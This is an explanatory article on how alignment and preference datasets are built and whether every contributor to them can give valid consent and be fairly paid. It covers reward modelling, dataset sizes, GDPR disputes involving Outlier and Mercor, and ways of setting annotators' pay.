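# Building alignment and preference datasets entirely from consented, fairly paid contributors

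## What alignment data is and how much of it is needed

Alignment data is material that people make to shape how a language model behaves. It consists of example answers, choices between answers, and records of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Developers use it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A contributor is anyone whose work or words end up in alignment data. Many contributors are annotators, who write, compare or rate answers as a task. They usually find the work through a crowd platform, a website such as Prolific where researchers post tasks directly, or through a data vendor, a company such as Scale AI that recruits annotators and sells the finished data. Other contributors, such as customers whose questions to a model later became prompts, never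 took on a task. Whether all of this data could come from people who agreed to its use and were fairly paid for it depends first on how much of it a model needs and what sort of work goes into it.

Pretraining alone makes a poor assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares how two models continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then rambled about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been post-trained, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Post-training covers nearly everything developers do to get from the first result to the second. Its three main methods are imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning (trial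 and error guided by a score) on tasks that a program can check.

### One prompt, three kinds of data

Another of Lambert's prompts is "How can I improve my sleep quality?" An annotator reads it and writes a good answer, such as advice to keep a regular bedtime, avoid caffeine late in the day and darken the room. The question and answer together are demonstration data. The model learns to imitate the answer by predicting it token by token, and training adjusts its internal weights according to each error. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta counted only errors in predicting the answer, not the prompt, because it wanted a model that replies to questions.

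Next, the partly trained model produces two answers to the same question, perhaps one in a single sentence and one laid out as a plan with headings. An annotator picks the better one, and that choice is preference data. Each choice carries little information, but Lambert explains that the method works so well because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The choice shows only which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

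Most later work follows a method from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, helped turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. These annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Meta's annotators compared two answers and also marked how much better their preferred answer was.

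To produce red-teaming data, the annotator instead plays a user who tries to get harmful replies from the model. This user might open with the question about sleep and then, over several messages, press for a dangerous dose of sedatives. If the model complies, the developers learn where it fails, and an annotator can write a safe reply or mark which of two replies was worse. Anthropic gathered part of its HH-RLHF dataset this way in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose about such work, recounts that crowdworkers tried to draw harmful replies from the model and chose the more harmful of each pair. Red-teaming data can therefore have exactly the same format as preference data, but producing it requires annotators to invent and read unpleasant material. In 35 per cent of Meta's safety comparisons, annotators judged both answers unsafe and could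 only pick the less bad one.

### From choices to a training signal

A model cannot imitate a choice the way it imitates a text. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, and Lambert derives it in a few lines. Suppose each answer has a hidden positive strength p, and that answer A beats answer B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as exp(r), so that scores can take any value, and divide top and bottom by exp(r_A). The result is

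P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the gap between the scores counts: adding ten to every score changes nothing, and equal scores give a probability of one half. Training then adjusts the reward model until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

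Suppose the reward model scores the one-sentence sleep answer 1 and the detailed plan 2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the plan is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If the annotator prefers the plan, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31 in natural logarithms, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator prefers the short answer, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The strength of each adjustment is one minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, about 2.7 times as strong. Unexpected choices therefore change the model most, which helps if the annotator noticed something the scores don't reflect but does harm if the annotator clicked without reading.

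Even careful people often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened annotators agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Reward models trained on these annotators' choices predicted the choices of other annotators about 70 per cent of the time, which is close to the highest accuracy possible given that disagreement.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step and no further human judgments. Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which needs the same human data but trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the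 chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

### How much data

The first datasets were small enough for a few dozen people to make. The rule of thumb in those years was 10,000 good demonstrations and 100,000 preferences, according to a 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, which described it as already out of date. Meta had collected far more preferences than that. The newsletter's guess, based partly on rumour, was that this cost $10–20 million or more for a single model.

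Recent public datasets are smaller than Meta's and rely on people who are harder to find. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, includes judgments on science, programming and 13 languages besides English, made by annotators who had to have relevant degrees, work experience or fluency. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged model answers to 30 legal tasks. It is a test set, but it contains the same kinds of judgment that developers train on. In the table, "history" marks datasets from before current practice.

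| Dataset | Year | Size | Who did the work | Public? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (history) | 2022 | about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations; 33,000 prompts with ranked answers | about 40 contractors | no | Ouyang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF (history) | 2022 | 122,387 helpfulness and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons | crowdworkers in the United States | yes | *Llama 2*; Chalkidis |
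| Llama 2 (history) | 2023 | 27,540 demonstrations; 1,418,091 comparisons | vendors' annotators, number unknown | no | *Llama 2* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 comparisons, each with 3–5 independent judgments | over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions | yes | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 | 2025 | no figure | no figure | no | Chalkidis |
| JudgmentBench | 2026 | 1,530 comparisons; 1,539 scores against written criteria | practising lawyers | yes | Yang and colleagues |

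Dataset sizes are not directly comparable because the units differ. OpenAI's 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers each, make between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties. But pairs from the same ranking overlap so heavily that Ouyang and colleagues had to treat them as one training item to stop the reward model from overfitting. HelpSteer3-Preference's count of 40,476 comparisons understates the labeling work, since they rest on at least 121,000 separate judgments. That is only about 20 to 30 judgments for each of the 6,400 contributors on the comparisons that survived filtering, so recruiting and training people must have taken a large share of the effort.

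Alignment datasets are tiny compared with pretraining datasets. Meta's comparisons averaged 798.5 tokens, counting the prompt, the earlier conversation and one of the two answers. Adding a second answer of average length to each brings the total to about 1.46 billion tokens. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, close to 1,400 times as many. The difference in human writing is even larger, because models wrote most of the tokens in the comparisons. The average prompt in *Llama 2* has 31 tokens and the average response 234, and the annotators contributed the prompts and a choice between answers. This difference in scale makes it sensible to ask about paying every annotator, while paying for the pretraining text is a much larger problem.

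Lambert favours the view that so little data can have such a large effect because post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has from pretraining. Lambert's example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged.

The amount of data needed differs between demonstrations and preferences. Meta's developers got better results when they set aside millions of ready-made demonstrations in favour of a few thousand better ones from their own vendors, and they stopped collecting at 27,540. They then reviewed 180 examples by hand and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', so they shifted their effort to collecting comparisons. Their reward models were still becoming more accurate at 1.4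 million comparisons.

Wang and colleagues used a dataset one thirty-fifth the size, HelpSteer3-Preference, to train reward models that scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench, a standard test of such models, roughly ten points above the best earlier result. But their best reward models started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. The 40,000 comparisons therefore supplemented whatever data Meta's annotators had contributed, which Meta has not published. A developer who wanted every contributor's consent could not simply take 40,000 as the target.

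One round of collection is not enough. As a model improves, its answers change, and a reward model trained only on the old answers quickly loses accuracy on the new ones. Meta therefore bought Llama 2's comparisons in weekly batches, always on answers from the latest versions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same cycle for Llama 3, except that for some prompts the annotators also edited the chosen answer. The edited version ranked above the chosen answer, which ranked above the rejected one. A consented dataset would need a standing workforce, or at least one that its makers could call back.

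### How the human part has changed

For some tasks, people no longer have to judge the outputs. A program can compare the result of a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run a piece of code against tests, and reinforcement learning can use pass or fail as the reward. People still write many of the problems and tests. The method works only when a program can check the output. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no rule can verify.

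Much professional work falls between the mathematics problem and the story, and for this work developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for judging the answer to one particular prompt. Lambert prints a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts. Half of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as that the answer contains exactly five objects and that each comes from a different culture and period. The rest are looser principles about clarity and relevance. A judge model checks an answer against each criterion, and the combined result serves as the reward. Rubrics written by experts are long. *Rubricon* (2026) reports an average of 14.7 criteria per rubric in HealthBench, a medical test set, and 16.6 in PRBench and 30.5 in ProfBench, which cover professional tasks. Writing thirty criteria requires stating in advance what a good answer contains,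 which is a different job from picking the better of two texts and draws on a different pool of recruits.

Rubrics are probably not a better use of an expert's time than pairwise comparisons. Yang and colleagues had a model answer each legal task at three levels of quality, then asked lawyers both to score the answers against existing expert-written rubrics and to compare them in pairs. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for the rubrics (1 would be a perfect match), and took less than half the time. Rank correlation moves in large jumps when there are only three levels, so the result for single judgments is probably a fairer guide. It was 0.669 for comparisons and 0.542 for rubrics, where 0.5 is chance. Comparison still did clearly better, but the study covered only 30 tasks in one profession, and the researchers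 created the quality differences by prompting.

Rubrics, by contrast, can be reused. Once an expert has written the criteria, a model can apply them to any number of new answers, and an outsider can see what it rewarded. Yang and colleagues also cite work in which training with rubrics beat training with preference-based reward models at following instructions. Comparisons and rubrics can be combined. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports, with at least three judging each pair. The researchers used the majority choices to learn rubrics, so the experts did not have to write any.

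Models have also taken over part of the judging. In AI feedback, a model gives the preference judgments or ratings in place of a person. By Lambert's figures for 2026, each judgment from a model costs less than a cent, while a human preference costs about a dollar and sometimes more than ten. Models have replaced people unevenly, but the replacement is nearly complete for demonstrations, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply in quantity, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Demonstration sets have grown as a result. OpenThoughts 3, a model-written dataset from 2025, has roughly 10 billion tokens, many times more than Meta's entire set of comparisons.

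The evidence on whether AI judgments can replace human preference data is mixed. Academic experiments often find that AI judgments train a model about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not much biased, while a model's judgments are consistent but repeat the same bias in every label. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for annotation, despite having the strongest models. Since human annotation costs a hundred times more, this suggests, though only indirectly, that the companies still need it.

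### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders have very little public information from which to estimate any of this for a current model. Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen), up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, for answers to ten questions. The questions covered who set the goals, how the company hired and trained annotators, where the prompts came from, how much preference data there was and whether anyone outside could see it. Chalkidis found detailed answers only for GPT, Claude and Llama, and those dated from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI had reported that 53 per cent of InstructGPT's annotators lived in Southeast Asia and 17 per cent in the United States, but Chalkidis found nothing further on the annotators for GPT-4 and its successors.

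The other companies disclosed no more. Anthropic's document for Claude 4 mentions workers, hired through several outside platforms, who select preferred outputs and test the model for weaknesses, but it doesn't say how many there were or how much data they produced. Google referred to industry guidance on responsible sourcing and gave no volumes. Chalkidis puts both Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2 in the range of millions of pairs, but the survey's own entry for Qwen records no volume, so the figure for Llama 2 is the last large one with a firm source. Of the six model families, only Claude has any public human preference data, the HH-RLHF dataset.

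Chalkidis offers several reasons for the decline: commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and the growing share of AI feedback. The survey cannot distinguish between these reasons because it relies on published documents, which don't show whether a company has stopped using human preferences or only stopped mentioning them. Chalkidis also sees a labour problem, since unreported work is easy to undervalue. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all of its human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it, and described the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models as unknown. Outsiders cannot tell how many people worked on a current assistant, so they cannot check what those people agreed to or earned.

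## Deciding whose consent is needed and what they must be told

An annotator may be the only person behind a piece of alignment data who signed anything. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes Katya (a pseudonym), who lost her content-marketing work to ChatGPT and then took contract jobs with the data vendor Mercor. On one project she read conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, and rated how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

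Suppose one of those users had asked the chatbot to correct an email to a landlord about a neighbour who drinks and shouts at night. The record would hold the email, the chatbot's answer and Katya's rating of that answer. The user wrote the prompt, and the neighbour appears in it without knowing the conversation exists. The model that answered had learned to write from text by a vast number of authors.

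### Three scopes of consent

Narrow consent covers the annotators, so Katya's agreement is enough. Middle consent adds the people who wrote the prompts and the people described in them, here the user and the neighbour. Wide consent also includes everyone whose writing was used to train any model involved. For this record, that means everyone who wrote the chatbot's pretraining data and, if a second model checked Katya's ratings, everyone who wrote that model's data.

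The narrow scope is too small for a dataset built entirely from consenting contributors, unless the annotators write every prompt and leave other people out of them. The user is a contributor because their words are in the record. The neighbour contributed nothing but has the most to lose if somebody recognises the description. The case for the wide scope is less direct, because a chatbot's answer draws on the work of the people who wrote its pretraining text but rarely contains their sentences. Asking them all would mean getting consent for text on the scale of pretraining.

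Prompts from annotators can still contain other people's information. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, OpenAI asked contractors, through the vendor Handshake AI, to upload real files from their past and current jobs, including spreadsheets, slide decks and code. A contractor who agrees to share a spreadsheet can't consent for the employer who owns it or the customers listed in it. Public collections of chatbot conversations, such as ShareGPT and WildChat, raise the same problem for many more people.

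### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid when it is informed, specific, freely given and revocable. Even ordinary annotation work can fail to meet the first condition. On Katya's first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging an answer. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. Her case seems common. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes workers who often don't know who they are labelling data for or what its purpose is.

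Vendors have a commercial reason for this secrecy, because competitors could learn from a list of tasks what a laboratory is working on. But a person who would happily improve a homework assistant may refuse to work for an army. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the US Department of War raised the ceiling of its agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026. A freelancer who doesn't know the client can't rule out military work, though the agreement doesn't show that Scale's freelancers do any. A vendor could keep the client's name confidential and still tell workers what kind of organisation it is and which uses the contract forbids.

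Annotators also need to know whether the data will be published. Anyone can download HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3-Preference, while most commercial data stays inside one company. An annotator may be willing to answer candidly about their own illness in one case but not the other. A company can be made to delete its copy, but that isn't possible for everyone who has downloaded a public dataset.

The data may also train a model to do the annotator's own job. Katya recognised this at once, since she was offered work training models to do what ChatGPT had taken from her. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, most of the workers interviewed from Outlier, Scale's freelance platform, believed they had been training their replacements, and one artist described feeling shame and guilt at automating a hoped-for career. They seem to have been left to work this out for themselves. A fair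 notice to a copywriter would state plainly that the client may use the data to automate copywriting. Nobody can promise that the copywriter will or won't lose work as a result, but the client knows how it intends to use the data.

Specific consent means a separate decision for each use. Mercor's first offer to Katya bundled a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer, and she signed immediately. An annotator might agree to a client training a model on their answers but object to the answers being published or resold, or to a model being trained on their recorded job interview. A single signature covering all of these uses doesn't show which ones the annotator accepts. For tasks with disturbing content, annotators also need a warning and a separate choice about whether to take part.

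Freely given consent requires a real chance to refuse and some time to think. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days of her starting. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, and an online induction was due to start 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Revocable consent means that she could change her mind later, but whether she could do so depends on what has happened to the data in the meantime.

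### Research consent, contracts and the GDPR

The word "consent" covers three arrangements that developed for different purposes. In research ethics, it protects research participants. A board usually reviews the study beforehand, and the researchers must explain its purpose and risks and let participants withdraw without penalty. Commercial annotation mostly falls outside this system because companies treat annotators as suppliers of a service, although a university that builds a dataset may well submit it to a board for review.

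A contract is a bargain in which the worker delivers answers, the company pays, and the terms usually transfer the rights in the text. Courts generally hold people to terms they signed without reading. The terms can also limit what a worker can do when something goes wrong. SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, cites a 2024 finding by Intercept Brasil that one crowdwork platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

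The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, treats an annotator's answers as personal data for as long as someone can link them to the annotator. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company may instead use the data because a contract requires it, or because it has a "legitimate interest" that it has weighed against the person's rights. If it relies on consent, it must meet a high standard, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

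| | Research consent | Contract | GDPR consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person agrees to | taking part in a study | an exchange of work for pay | a stated use of personal data |
| Can pay depend on it? | yes, but boards watch for pressure | yes, that is the bargain | doubtful if the work doesn't need the data |
| Leaving | at any time, without penalty | as the terms allow | at any time, for future use |
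| Who checks | an ethics board, beforehand | a court or arbitrator, after a dispute | a regulator, often after a complaint |

European regulators distrust consent that workers give to whoever controls their pay, because workers may fear the consequences of refusing even if the employer never threatens any. The European Data Protection Board, through which national regulators agree common positions, accepted employees' consent in its 2020 guidelines only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no adverse consequences. Most annotators are officially freelancers, but the reasoning is based on dependence, so it applies equally to someone who gets their next task from the same platform.

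Terms also change after people have signed up. In Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, the company told workers it might ask for proof of identity, such as a driving licence, but didn't mention measuring faces. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier and its sister platforms, provides for selfies, recordings and facial measurements at sign-up "and at regular intervals thereafter". The omission from the earlier policy doesn't prove that nobody was scanning faces in 2024. But a person who joined then agreed to a document without that provision, and under its terms any change took effect as soon as the company posted it. That may be enough for a contract, but it is very weak as informed and specific consent.

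### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of individual Outlier workers. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000. Two complaints went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators of France, Italy and the Netherlands. As Rijo explains, Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so the procedure for passing such cases to a single lead regulator doesn't apply. The four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about the platform.

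Much of the dispute concerns trackers, small pieces of code that websites use for advertising and analytics. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, counts up to 19 of them. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), noyb's Dutch complaint lists connections that one worker's computer made on 22 May 2026 to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. DiPLab, a Paris research group that worked with noyb, found that such a log could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session.

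noyb also objects to repeated identity checks by the verification firm Persona, for which workers submit identity documents and video of their faces. And it alleges that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no answer. That last grievance matters a good deal for consent, since people can hardly withdraw data that they can't find out about.

Scale replied on 28 October that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent to them, and called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said the practices serve to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. Fraud is a real problem in this work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including Outlier accounts. Scale also said that it does not sell contributors' personal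 data or use this information to train customers' models.

The claim of disclosure has good support, since Scale AI's 2025 policy describes the face checks, the pixel tags and the sharing of personal information with advertising and social media networks. The claim of consent is harder to reconcile with the policy, which lists 14 purposes for using contributors' data and a legal basis for each, but never lists consent as a basis. The identity checks, for example, rest on Scale's legitimate interest in preventing fraud.

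Screen monitoring follows the same pattern. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examines an August 2026 notice that allows Scale to capture a worker's screen about once a minute on some projects, sometimes including other tabs or information about third parties. Workers switch the tool on themselves, but Scale states in the notice that it doesn't rely on GDPR consent. Workers who refuse can still do unmonitored work on Outlier, but they can't do paid sessions on projects that require monitoring.

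Scale seems to use "consent" in the everyday sense of accepting the terms. Its practices may still be lawful, because legitimate interest is a proper legal ground for many of them. Face checks are harder to justify, since the GDPR bans using biometric data to identify people unless a listed exception applies, and the exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interest. Whether the trackers were lawful will depend largely on what workers saw and clicked. As of 3 November 2026, no regulator had found wrongdoing, and noyb had not announced a date for a decision.

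### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 intruders got into Mercor's systems, reportedly through a weakness in the open-source software LiteLLM. Bindley (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, counted at least seven class actions against the company by 22 April. Meta paused its work with Mercor and began its own investigation. By July, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach.

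The details of what the intruders took are less certain because they come mainly from the people suing. According to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*, a plaintiff in one of the earliest suits, from 1 April, put the number of people affected at more than 40,000. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm acting for plaintiffs, describes a 21 April suit over roughly four terabytes of data, of which about three were allegedly interview videos and identity documents. The plaintiffs also list background checks, tax and bank details, and screenshots that monitoring software took on workers' own computers.

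Poor security and improper collection are separate charges, since a worker can validly consent to a passport scan that is later stolen. The accusations that bear on consent concern what Mercor did with the data before the theft. Bindley reports that plaintiffs allege Mercor shared vetting data, including background checks, with partners in breach of federal rules, passed monitoring data to clients, and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. They also allege that it trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies, which would extend the problem from the narrow scope to the middle one.

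Mercor said it strongly disputed these "speculative claims" and would answer them in court. The claims were untested when Bindley reported them, and Meta's decision to stop work is not evidence either way. Some may never be resolved publicly. ClaimsHero, which recruits claimants and so has an interest in the matter, points out that Mercor's worker agreement sends disputes to arbitration, which is usually private.

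If the interview allegation is true, it is a clear failure of specific consent, because a person who records an interview to get a job hasn't agreed to its use as training data. The thieves could take only data that Mercor had kept, so recruiters who ask for a face scan and an hourly stream of screenshots should tell workers in advance how long they will store each and what a leak would expose.

### How withdrawal works

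Withdrawal is easiest before anyone has released the data or trained on it. The dataset's maker needs a separately stored table that links each contributor to a code and each code to its records. When someone withdraws, the maker looks up their code, deletes the records and confirms that they are gone. If the maker destroys the table to protect contributors' privacy, it can no longer find their records. A workable compromise would be to keep the table until a stated date and tell contributors that they can withdraw until then.

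The amount of data lost when a contributor withdraws depends on who withdraws. If several annotators judged each comparison, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, the others' judgments remain usable after one annotator leaves. If the author of a prompt withdraws, everything built on that prompt must be removed, including judgments from annotators who still consent. For a ranking of nine answers, as at OpenAI, this means losing 36 comparison pairs. Middle consent therefore makes a dataset more vulnerable to withdrawals as well as harder to collect.

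After release, the maker can publish a corrected version, stop distributing the old one and ask known users to delete it. Requiring people to register before they download gives the maker a list of users to ask. The maker can't retrieve copies that others have already merged into their own datasets. The maker of an open dataset should therefore tell contributors, before they agree, that withdrawal after publication will be incomplete.

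Deleting the record after a model has trained on it doesn't remove its effect on the model. Training on the record slightly changed an enormous number of internal weights, and later examples changed the same weights again, so there is no separate part to take out. The dependable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model from before it trained on the record and repeat all the training since. For alignment data, this takes much less computing than repeating pretraining, but the withdrawn preference may also have affected data collected later. It helped train a reward model, which was then used to train the language model. If the developer collected comparisons in weekly batches, as Meta did for Llama 2, the annotators in later weeks were judging answers from models that the preference had already influenced. Strictly undoing a choice from the third week would mean discarding every later week's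 work.

Researchers are developing a shortcut called machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the record, but it is hard to prove that the adjustment has worked. A developer can more reasonably promise to delete the record from storage and leave it out of every later training run. That roughly matches the GDPR, under which withdrawing consent stops future use but doesn't make earlier use unlawful. People also have a right to erasure. Whether that right covers a trained model depends on whether the model still contains personal data, which European regulators said in 2024 must be decided case by case.

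The remaining harm depends on the kind of data. A single vote for answer A over answer B reveals almost nothing about the voter, so its slight effect on a reward model is easy to accept. A demonstration in which someone describes a miscarriage could do more harm, because a model might reproduce parts of it. Developers could reasonably give contributors longer to reconsider personal writing than to reconsider votes.

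The surest protection for contributors is a working way to withdraw consent before training begins. PYMNTS reported that X, the social network, agreed to stop training AI on its EU users' personal data until they had a way to withdraw consent. Annotators could ask for the same condition.

### Can people who need the money consent?

Many annotators take this work because they have little choice. The Guardian quotes an Outlier worker as saying, "A lot of us were really desperate". The German development agency GIZ (2026) describes a global workforce concentrated in poorer countries, where high youth unemployment and weak regulation leave people with few other options. This raises the objection that agreement under such pressure isn't free, so even a well-written consent form can't make a dataset from these workers consensual.

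Applied strictly, this would rule out most paid work, since most people work because they need money. A developer could comply by hiring only people with comfortable savings, but that would secure consent that was less open to doubt by taking income away from everyone else. Katya enjoyed her first project and thought the pay was good, and it would be hard to tell her that her agreement didn't count. People who need money have fewer options, but they can still choose well among them, provided that the employer hasn't created the need or lied about the job.

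The reply works for the job itself but not for the extra demands attached to it. Someone who needs the wage can meaningfully agree to rate chatbot answers, but can't freely refuse advertising trackers or the reuse of an interview recording if refusing means losing that wage, and the employer knows it. If the work could go ahead without an extra demand, workers should be able to refuse it and keep the job. Employers may be justified in requiring identity checks where account fraud is common, provided they offer another way to prove one's identity, but the work almost certainly doesn't require LinkedIn's tracker.

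Platforms answer that nobody has to take any particular task. Scale told SOMO that contributors "choose when and how much they work", according to Tech Policy Press. But Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years at DiPLab, told Reuters that people work when the platform wants them to and has tasks available. Workers told him of bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny, which allows about seven minutes a task with no sleep. Someone behind on the rent may feel less free to ignore such an offer than someone with savings.

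Consent alone can't protect contributors with few alternatives, because they will agree to poor terms as sincerely as to good ones. Ethics boards deal with a similar problem by refusing some studies, however many people volunteer. Annotation needs similar limits on what employers may ask for and how little they may pay.

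## Deciding what counts as fair pay

The minimum pay for annotators depends on whose wages serve as the benchmark. Suppose a San Francisco company hires three annotators, one each in Nairobi, Manila and San Francisco, to compare pairs of answers to the question about sleep. All three do the same work, and their judgments are worth the same to the company. The company could use at least five different standards to set their pay.

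### Five yardsticks for one task

The legal minimum wage where the annotator works is the easiest standard to apply. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires researchers who use crowdsourcing or contract work to pay at least the minimum hourly rate of the region where people do the work. Under this standard, the company would look up three minimum wages and pay three different rates for the same comparison.

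In San Francisco, the NeurIPS rule requires more of a buyer than federal law does. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues explain in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) that the Fair Labor Standards Act, which established the US minimum wage, doesn't apply to crowdworkers because they are independent contractors. A company can therefore obey the act and still pay an annotator less than the minimum, so the NeurIPS rule depends largely on researchers' willingness to follow it. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), a review of research from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences and Springer's journals, found that the conferences' policies on crowdworkers had not carried over into practice.

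Paying the minimum wage where the buyer is located would give all three annotators San Francisco's rate, so the company could no longer save money by sending the work abroad. But the rate depends on who counts as the buyer. If the company orders the data from a vendor registered in Manila, the vendor is the annotators' direct customer, and the Manila minimum would apply to everyone the vendor hires. The rule works only if it defines the buyer as the company that ultimately uses the data.

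A living wage is an estimate of what a worker needs to pay for food, housing, health care and other basics in a particular place. It makes a better pay floor than the legal minimum wage, which a government may have set low or left unchanged for years. The estimate depends on the assumed household size and number of earners. It also assumes full-time work, so an annotator whose project lasts four days can earn a living wage for every hour and still be unable to pay the month's rent.

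Platforms and vendors can also set their own pay floors, but how binding these are depends on the wording. The data vendor Appen states in *AI ethics how fair pay benefits our crowd contributors* that it bases pay on the contributor's local market and pays above the minimum wage everywhere. In its *Crowd Code of Ethics*, it promises only to "strive" to do so. A contributor who earned less than the minimum wage could show that Appen had broken the first commitment, but would struggle to show that it had broken the second.

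Equal pay for equal work would give all three annotators the same rate, and San Francisco's laws or job market would probably determine how high it had to be. Supporters can point out that the company gets the same judgment from each annotator, so it keeps whatever it saves by paying less in Nairobi. The main objection is that the same dollars buy much more in Nairobi, so equal pay leaves the annotator in San Francisco worst off. A single rate would also remove one motive for lying about location and buying European accounts on the black market described earlier, which platforms use to justify repeated face checks. People in countries a platform doesn't serve would still have a reason to buy accounts.

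| Yardstick | What the three annotators would earn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum where the annotator works | three different rates | may be too low to live on |
| Legal minimum where the buyer is | San Francisco's minimum for all | a buyer can route the order through a vendor elsewhere |
| Local living wage | three different rates | estimates vary, and they assume full-time work |
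| Platform's own floor | whatever the platform chooses | the platform can change or weaken it |
| Equal pay | one rate for all | the same sum buys different standards of living |

### Effective hourly pay

Every yardstick gives an amount per hour, so a buyer also has to decide which hours count. Effective hourly pay divides everything an annotator earns by all the time the work takes:

effective hourly pay = total pay / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

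Díaz and colleagues cite a survey by the labour researcher Janine Berg, in which crowdworkers spent 18 minutes on unpaid activities, such as searching for tasks, for every hour of paid work. An annotator paid a nominal $10 an hour therefore works 78 minutes (1.3 hours) to earn $10, an effective rate of about $7.69 an hour. To raise the effective rate to $10, the buyer would have to pay $13 for each hour of tasks.

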